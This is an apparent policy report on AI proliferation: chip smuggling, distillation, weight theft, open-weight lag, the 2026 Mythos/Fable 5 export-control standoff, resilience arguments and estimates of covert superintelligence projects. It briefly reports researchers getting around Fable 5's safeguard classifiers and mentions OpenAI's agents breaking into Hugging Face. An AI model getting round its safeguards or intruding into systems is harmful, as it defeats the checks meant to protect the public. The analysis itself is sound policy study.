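At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each sells, and estimated about 700,000 smuggled chips. Both inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The smuggling detection rate is also little more than an educated guess, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. At the top of Epoch AI's range, China smuggled in more AI compute than it got from all legal sources.

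Trade records suggest that smuggling is large. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Enforcement can work, though. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But the American agency responsible for the controls has a small enforcement budget. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made more than twice the agency's annual enforcement budget from just three reported cases.

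Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public admission. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after learning that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said Nvidia had followed the export rules and found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating. Huang's testimony settles whether smuggling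 happens, but he gave no numbers, so it doesn't narrow the estimates of how many chips are smuggled.

Renting chips abroad is the biggest of the three channels, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, ByteDance uses Nvidia chips in Norway, and most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers there, and the drives held training data that could have taken months to send over the internet. They planned to fly home with the finished model. A data centre's owner or a government can end a lease at any time, as the November rule on data centres abroad may show, but neither can take back a model that the renter has already trained.

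### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions, records its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains its own model to imitate them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of doing this. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months.

An experiment with DeepSeek's models shows how much capability distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can transfer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a standard mathematics test and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. After training on R1's outputs, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that is slightly smaller than R1 (counting only the parameters used for each token) scored 94.3% and 62.1%. A Qwen model about 25 times smaller than R1 by the same measure scored 83.9% on the mathematics but only 33.8% on the science. Distillation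 needs little data: Epoch AI estimates around 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for R1, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Epoch AI thinks distillation can make a follower's compute go several times further, but sees limits. Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use. Learning to reason well across many kinds of task takes a lot of trial and error, which the follower has to do with its own compute. A leader can also keep its best models private.

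Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks in July 2026 but lagged far behind them in mathematics and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that distillation could explain the difference. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Moonshot distilled Claude but thinks this is far from a full explanation of the model's performance. Kimi K3 is the largest open model so far, and its size explains many of its gains.

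American law may not prohibit distillation. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) said it was uncertain whether the laws on computer hacking, copyright or economic espionage cover it. A bill that senators introduced in April would help make it explicitly illegal.

### Stolen and published weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities at once. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the commission that China had little reason to steal AI until recently. It has more reason now because the best models give an advantage in hacking and developers no longer offer all of them to the public. If China wants to know what Anthropic's restricted Mythos model can do, Lohn said, it has to steal it. AI companies are also easier targets than defence contractors, since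 many are young and have little experience with sophisticated espionage. Lohn cited no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

Publishing the weights has the same effect as theft, except that every state gets them. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone can strip out its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible. A state with no AI industry can now download a model a few months behind the frontier, usually a Chinese one.

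Downloading a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's high-end GB300 chips, and Mozilla's report on open-source AI lists a configuration of 64 or more accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla describes such a model as open but not runnable by most who have it. The hardware requirement is an obstacle for a small company but hardly one for a government.

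Armed forces also get models this way. McFaul and Bresnick read thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the Chinese military for *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Units asked for DeepSeek models to command groups of unmanned vehicles, analyse flight paths and support propaganda. One laboratory requested sixteen banned H100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial companies, not the Chinese government, build China's best models, so slowing those companies should also slow the military. The documents show what units asked for, but not how much they received or how well it worked.

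### People and ideas

Methods spread as researchers move, talk and publish. Lohn says that China has recruited AI researchers abroad through schemes such as its Thousand Talents programme, and has coerced some into returning. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them now stay there to work than in the past. Higher pay draws researchers towards the United States. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

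Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for followers to reproduce it. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, several other developers had built their own, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited details. Leaders also adopt followers' ideas, particularly from open models. For example, American companies began adapting DeepSeek's techniques almost at once.

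### How far behind the followers are

Published estimates of how far the follower trails the leader range from about two to ten months. Nearly all of them measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a newsletter essay, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score, which is a forecast and much less certain.

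Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they measure different capabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general capability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the best public closed models on December 3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and found that the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in its own hacking tests in the middle of the year, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

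The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so private tests are probably the better guide to what a state could do with an open model. The gap can also be wider on harder tasks. In simulated break-ins by the testing company Vals, an open DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder of the two scenarios, the DeepSeek model scored 21 out of 31 and the OpenAI model scored 27.

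Timing also adds noise to estimates of the gap. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, it was only 64 days behind, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. Scores also rise in jumps, as companies release new models. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind if compared with GPT-5, which it narrowly beat, or five months behind if compared with Gemini 3 Pro, which narrowly beat it.

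The measured lag also depends on which follower is compared. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is similar, at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. These figures exclude models that the leaders have not released, so the true lag is longer. For the abilities that matter most to national security, half a year is a fair estimate of the gap between what the leaders sell and what a well-equipped follower can use.

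### Why a follower with less compute can stay close

The United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours, which quotes an estimate that this alone should put China about 13 months behind. A simple calculation shows why such a large ratio produces such a short lag. A developer's effective compute is its FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates from early 2025 that compute was growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, or 13.8-fold together. If the leader has *R* times as much effective compute as the follower, and both grow *g*-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after ln *R* / ln *g* years:

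ln 16 / ln 13.8 ≈ 1.06 years, or about 13 months

Anything that lets the follower get more out of its chips reduces *R*. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Dividing an *R* of 16 by four gives a lag of ln 4 / ln 13.8 years, or about six months, which matches most test results. The match is partly luck, because growth rates change and a country's total compute is not one company's budget. But it does show that a follower can stay within a year of the leader without matching its spending.

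Of the ways to save compute that Epoch AI considers, only distillation clearly helps followers more than leaders, and Epoch AI doubts that it makes up for having a tenth of the compute. A shortage of chips encourages frugal invention, but leaders can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Copied ideas benefit both sides. Followers have stayed a short time behind leaders without catching up, as one would expect if this reasoning is right.

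Distillation and copied ideas also depend on having someone ahead to learn from, so they can bring a follower near the frontier but not past it. To pull ahead, the follower would need its own breakthrough or a much larger supply of chips. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough, and catching up at least puts a follower in a better position to use one.

### How much time restrictions buy

CSIS concludes that export controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. The same formula gives a rough estimate of the possible delay. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China, so *R* would be about 50 if China had only its own chips.

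| China's compute | Lag with distillation | Lag without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Today's supply (*R* = 16) | About 6 months | About 13 months |
| Its own chips only (*R* = 50) | About 12 months | About 18 months |

The figures in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. Cutting off foreign chips would take years to have its full effect, because China would keep the chips it already has and older chips stay useful. According to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the 20 most powerful documented clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on chips from the H100's generation. Still, the table suggests that restrictions are worth months, and perhaps a year if governments enforced all of them strictly. It also suggests that stopping distillation would do about as much as cutting off all foreign chips, and would take effect sooner.

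The delay caused by export controls may not last. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. The controls protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, as does Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the United States should sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology, which would also benefit Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about later years.

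AISI describes the lag in cybersecurity as a period in which defenders can prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Those who can already use the best closed models benefit first, and half a year is not long to prepare. Lohn points out that writing a patch is easier than getting it installed, because some systems cannot easily be shut down and some patches cause crashes. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, an open-weight model found flaws in Firefox this way for about $1,000 per browser version, before the patches had reached users.

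A lead could also give the leader room to slow down and work on safety. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and argued against slowing down, saying that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours replies that China keeps up only with American help. It argues that if American companies paused for six months, Chinese companies might catch up, but they would then have no stronger model to distil and only about a sixteenth as much compute as the Americans. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on governments keeping the chip restrictions in place during the pause, and a follower could still pull ahead by finding a better method.

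A month's lag also represents a larger gap in ability than it used to. Mowshowitz remarks that Kimi K3's lag is shorter than those of earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now", because the leaders improve faster. Epoch AI expects AI to do more of the research within a few years, which would favour whoever can run the most copies of the best model. A follower could then fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stayed the same.

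## What non-state actors can obtain and what they cannot build

Non-state groups can copy, buy or steal AI in many of the same ways as states, but they differ greatly in what they can do with it. A few AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build frontier models. They have the money, chips and staff, but they work openly, in countries whose governments can give them orders. Small research groups in universities and start-ups have skilled people but little compute, and mostly want to publish or sell what they make. Criminal groups want money and already have experience hacking. Terrorist groups want to cause harm, and few have good scientists or engineers.

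### What it costs to build a model and to run one

| What a group wants | Chips it needs | Rough cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier company's whole stock | 600,000 H100-equivalents | $20 billion |
| One frontier training run | 100,000 H100s for 100 days | $240 million |
| Its own copy of Kimi K3 | At least eight GB300s | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| A mid-sized open-weight model, adapted | Eight H100s for under three days | About $500 |

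The top row is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute held by SpaceXAI, which has the least of the five leading developers, valued at the H100's release price of $34,000. Newer chips give more compute for the money, so the true cost is probably lower. For the training run, the table spreads each chip's price over the 3.9 years it stays useful for frontier training, or about a dollar an hour. Electricity, buildings, salaries and failed experiments would add a great deal.

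Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token. Suppose a group fine-tunes a model that uses 30 billion weights for each token, on 4 billion tokens, the amount that Epoch AI thinks was enough to distil DeepSeek-R1:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is roughly 700,000 times less computation than the training run for Grok 4 used. One H100 working with 16-bit numbers at 40% of its peak would take about 500 hours. Renting costs more than the dollar an hour assumed here, and a model as large as Kimi K3 would need more chips, but a small company or a criminal gang could still afford it.

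A group with no chips can pay for access to a company's model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists a price of $10 per million input tokens for the company's best public model at the time. But Anthropic can refuse a customer's requests or close the account.

### Whether a group without a state could build superintelligence

A criminal or terrorist group that wanted as much compute as SpaceXAI would need nearly as many chips as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China in total by the end of 2025. If they were H100s, they would draw more than 800 megawatts. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points to an October attack in which hackers may have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Thieves with that much money could in theory pay for a training run, but they would still have to find sellers,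 a site, a power supply and a few hundred people able to do the work.

Falling training costs make the barrier lower each year. Suppose a group owns 1,000 H100s, which cost $34 million, and runs them for 100 days. With 16-bit numbers it gets about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 140 times less than Grok 4 took. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the group could match the Grok 4 run after:

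ln 140 / ln 3 ≈ 4.5 years

Cheaper chips would shorten the time a small group needs to match the leaders' present models. A superintelligence would presumably need a bigger training run, though nobody knows how much bigger, and each tenfold increase adds about two years. On these assumptions a small group is very unlikely to build one first, because the leaders would have advanced for years by the time it caught up with their present models.

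The calculation is more worrying under a ban, because if the leading companies stopped, the amount of compute needed would keep shrinking until small groups could afford it. The figures above suggest that this would take longer than the few years Miotti expects, at least for a group with 1,000 chips, unless someone finds a much better method. A ban should also slow the decline, since the leading companies find many of the efficiency gains through their own large experiments.

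AI that does AI research could make this estimate wrong. Anyone can now rent or download a model that writes good code, and a small group might use one in place of the researchers it cannot hire. But each copy needs chips to run on, so a company with 600,000 chips gets far more of this help than a group with 1,000. There is also some doubt about how good the help is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe tests in which frontier AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and tasks where it isn't. That is only partly reassuring, because researchers can check a cheaper way to train a model fairly easily, by training a small one and measuring it.

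Any sizable project also needs a physical site. If the host government objects, it can cut off the power or seize the chips. If it knowingly shelters the project, other states can put pressure on that government, and the project is no longer really stateless. A group could hide from a weak or inattentive government, but countries with such governments usually don't have hundreds of megawatts to spare.

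AI companies are the exception among non-state actors, since several are openly trying to build superintelligence and have the means to do so. But they too depend on their host state, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could act quickly against one of them.

### Mythos and Fable 5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all of them without human guidance. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared that attackers could use the same skill, so it limited the model to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software,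 to give them time to fix the flaws first.

Anthropic did not expect the head start to last. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. AISI had already seen one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began from another model that same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By June 2, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely to the public.

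A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released one as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of security partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with smaller AI systems called classifiers that check for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also stop many harmless requests.

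On Friday, June 12, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official had confirmed the order and that it was the first known use of export controls of this kind.

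The government acted after learning that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers worked for Amazon, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the order gave no details and that the method was narrow, since it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government always reacted this strictly. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and open process.

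Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them found the same flaws, and that all of them could write the one working attack demonstration Fable 5 had produced. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also reported that the Commerce Department's own testers considered the safeguards extremely strong, but the case for the order has not been made public in comparable detail.

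The two sides settled within three weeks. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms for programmers. It also promised the government early access to future models, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and compute for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Since October 6 security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access, depending on their work.

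Gold reported that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI said that this should not become the normal way to release models. By the summer, AISI had tested a version, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It did better than Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival in this skill had therefore lasted about three months at most.

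Open-weight models took longer. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged that China's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June, but well short of the strongest closed American models. Based on the lag that Barry measured in October, its successor, GLM-5.3, matches closed models from roughly the time Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 may still fall short of Mythos, since an average over many tests can hide a gap on the hardest ones. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the company that makes GLM, predicted in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

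The American government could shut off Fable 5 in an evening because one company controlled the weights, but no such order can recall an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's new voluntary scheme for reviewing models left out open-weight ones.

### Keeping capabilities away from rogue actors

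The fullest plan for restricting access is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They want states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance, strengthen their own economies and armies, and keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists. They think even rivals can agree on this last aim, because no government wants terrorists to have such tools.

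They propose guarding three things:

- **Chips.** Governments would know where high-end AI chips are, by following shipments, tracking stocks, checking that owners really retire old chips, and adding features that report a chip's location.
- **Weights.** Developers would protect their most capable models from thieves and from insiders, including employees who might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it.
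- **Access.** Developers would check who their customers are and refuse dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply known pathogens.

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare chips to uranium, but the comparison fits training models much better than running them. A tracking system that accounted for 99.99% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would still miss about 1,700, which is far too few to train a frontier model but more than enough to run a copy of Kimi K3. Tracking chips can therefore stop a rogue group from training its own powerful model, but not from running one that someone else has trained.

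Protecting weights helps until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so the protection lasts about that long. It would last longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI. ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about what would happen to a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Three thought a gradual release to trusted users was at least as likely as any other outcome, and a fourth expected the state to keep the model secret. In November, however, Moonshot was still publishing the weights of its best model.

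Control of access is the most precise tool, because a developer can refuse a few requests and serve everyone else. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to users who trick it, but a developer can make tricking a model harder and less rewarding. A criminal who fails with Fable 5 may then turn to an open-weight model that is six months behind and refuses nothing.

### The case for resilience

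Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan assume that very capable models will stay widely available. They therefore argue that much of the effort should go into making society harder to harm, whoever has the models. For software, that means finding flaws early, installing fixes quickly and being able to keep working after a break-in. They call this resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become the central one, but they favour a broad mix of defences and are not asking governments to give up restrictions. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) contains a stronger warning, that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, for example by worsening inequality.

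The events of 2026 give some support to the case for resilience. The partners in Anthropic's programme used Mythos to repair software before attackers could get a similar model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions.

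Defenders are often slow, though. Henry Papadatos, a specialist in AI risk, told The Next Web that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that, in Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks against six releases of the browser before the repairs had reached users. Anthropic also concluded that finding flaws is no longer the hard part, and that the delay now comes from checking, reporting and repairing them.

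So many critical software flaws came to light in October 2026, including in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert, who writes about open models, wondered whether he had underestimated the danger from them. He took the strain on the specialists who respond to attacks as a sign of "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs. That is a fair reading of one bad month, but specialists who are already strained have little spare capacity for a larger wave, and AISI's figures suggest that the warning time is getting shorter.

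### Which approach suits which danger

Restricting a model that is good at hacking can only delay when criminals get the same capability. A single software fix can protect every copy of a program once people install it, so a delay of three to six months is useful if banks, hospitals and power companies use it to make repairs. Restricting the model for longer would probably fail, because other developers will build models with the same skill and some will publish them.

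Biological weapons make a stronger case for withholding models. A new vaccine takes months at best, so one successful attack could kill a great many people before any defence was ready. Lack of expertise has been an obstacle for attackers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and laboratories in the 1990s, but its anthrax came from a harmless vaccine strain. A model with public weights that supplied the missing advice would remove that obstacle for good. An attacker would still need physical materials, so screening DNA orders can help whichever model the attacker has. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention this screening as an example for AI companies to follow, but it is just as much a form of resilience.

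Tracking chips makes most sense for superintelligence, because training it takes so many of them. Resilience may not work against a system that can defeat any defence. Narayanan and Kapoor do not address that case, since they think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They argue that organisations and institutions limit what even very capable AI can do. If so, defenders with good AI of their own would have a reasonable chance against a latecomer's system. Otherwise, the only safe time to intervene is before the training run finishes.

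The most effective measures against one danger can thus do little against another. Tracking large numbers of chips would do little to stop a gang that needs eight. A rule against publishing models with dangerous biological skills might work, but the United States and China would both have to enforce it, and it would most hurt small research groups, which rely on open models because they cannot afford to build their own.

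## Estimating how large a hidden project could be and how fast it would move

There is no known case of a state building superintelligence in secret, so analysts cannot estimate the risk by counting past attempts. They can break it into parts and put a number on each:

- the chance that someone tries;
- the compute they could gather without others noticing;
- the time they would need to reach dangerous capability with that compute and any ideas that leak to them;
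- the chance that others discover the project before then.

Suppose a project needs *T* years, and others have a chance *d* of discovering it in any one year. Then:

risk = P(someone tries) × (1 − *d*)^*T*

More compute shortens *T*, but a larger project is also easier to find, which raises *d*. The chance that someone tries depends on the other parts too, since a government that expects to be caught has less reason to start.

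### The Plan A estimate

The fullest public attempt to estimate these numbers accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The scenario describes Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and nobody builds it until 2040. The group says companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. Each country moves nearly all its AI chips into data centres that the other can inspect, so the deal's safety depends on how many chips stay outside them.

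A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could secure between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and did so competently. The supplement gives this range an 80% chance of containing the true figure. It forecasts a global stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, some twelve times what Stanford HAI counts now, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

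*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is close to the top of the interval, so it is better read as a bad case than as the expected one.

The estimate depends mainly on how concentrated the chip industry is, since inspectors could follow new chips from the few factories that make them. Most existing chips sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead inspectors to most of the others. The estimate also assumes that American officials carry out the plan well. A less competent government would miss more chips, and if China saw the deal coming two years ahead, it would have more time to divert them.

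A small share of the world's compute can be a large share of one country's. In the scenario, China holds about 8% of the world's AI compute before the deal, so hiding 1.4% of the world total would take more than a sixth of its chips, and hiding 0.25% would take about 3%. The estimate doesn't cover cheating by the United States, which holds 80% in the scenario. If an American agency hid 3% of US chips, it would have 5 million H100-equivalents, more than the top of China's range.

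### Two checks on the estimate

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used public data to make a rough count of the world's frontier AI chips. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

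A million chips is about 5% of the total, several times the top of the Plan A interval. But the two figures measure different things. Most chips without a known owner probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked up, and governments with access to sales records would identify more owners than researchers using public sources. Still, the gap shows how much the Plan A estimate depends on inspectors getting those records and using them well.

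Chip smuggling provides another check. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% of the world's stock, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Investigators and reporters have found evidence of smuggled chips amounting to roughly a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself. Enforcement was weak, though, and smugglers only had to get chips past customs, whereas a project that broke the Plan A deal would have to keep its chips hidden from inspectors for years. The smuggling figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how much could be hidden under a badly run agreement, but a poor guide for a well-run one.

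### What 500,000 hidden chips could do

In the branch of the scenario that follows a hidden project, the authors give it about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the 200 million in the world. One H100 working with 16-bit numbers performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run at half their peak for 100 days, the total is:

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about four times the compute used to train Grok 4 and about thirty times the estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025. A quarter of a percent of the world's chips in 2029 could therefore carry out a larger training run than any publicly known today. In the scenario, though, about half of the world's compute goes to AI research and development, so the open projects together have 200 times as much as the hidden one.

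A hidden developer that used all its chips for one 100-day run would have to stop its experiments during that time.

Supplying the power would be a burden but does not rule the project out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 500,000 would need about 650. But new chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing power per watt each year. If the hidden chips were released four years after the H100 on average, they would match that computing power with only about 100 megawatts, which a large state could generate itself.

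### How long the project would take

Most of the danger comes from an intelligence explosion. Its speed depends on compute because a developer needs chips to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train the next model. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the compute would go through the explosion about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 (Larsen, 2026, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*).

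The slowdown is less than tenfold because better training methods partly make up for the lost compute. In the model behind the guess, a system's ability depends on the total compute spent on training it, with each FLOP counting for more when the training methods are better. Cutting all compute tenfold at first slows progress tenfold. But the developer keeps its existing models and continues to find better methods, so each remaining FLOP becomes more valuable and progress partly recovers. The recovery is incomplete because finding better methods also takes compute. Its size depends on how quickly researchers run out of good ideas. If new ideas were almost impossible to find, the full tenfold slowdown would remain.

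Larsen's colleagues got the interval by running the model with many combinations of assumptions. Some inputs are opinions. For example, they polled AI researchers to estimate how much research depends on experiments. Larsen says the largest uncertainty is how fast methods are currently improving.

The rule gives a rough idea of how long the hidden project would need. Suppose the leading company would have 20 million H100-equivalents in 2029, or a tenth of the world's compute, about the share OpenAI has now. A project with 500,000 has a fortieth of that. If every tenfold cut means a sixfold slowdown, a fortyfold cut means:

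6^(log₁₀ 40) ≈ 18

The hidden project would take about 18 years to make the progress the leader would have made in one. The table repeats this calculation for other amounts of compute. It extrapolates the rule well beyond a tenfold cut, so the results show only the general size of the delay.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Years to cover one year of the leader's progress | Chance of staying hidden that long |
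|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 36 (12–64) | 1% |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 18 (7–28) | 12% |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7.5 (4–10) | 40% |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 4.6 (3–6) | 57% |

In the scenario, the leaders are one to two years from superintelligence when the deal begins, so the hidden project might need up to twice as long as the table shows. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project calculated "somewhere north of a decade" for a project with 1.5% of world compute. The table's simpler rule gives five to nine years for about that much compute.

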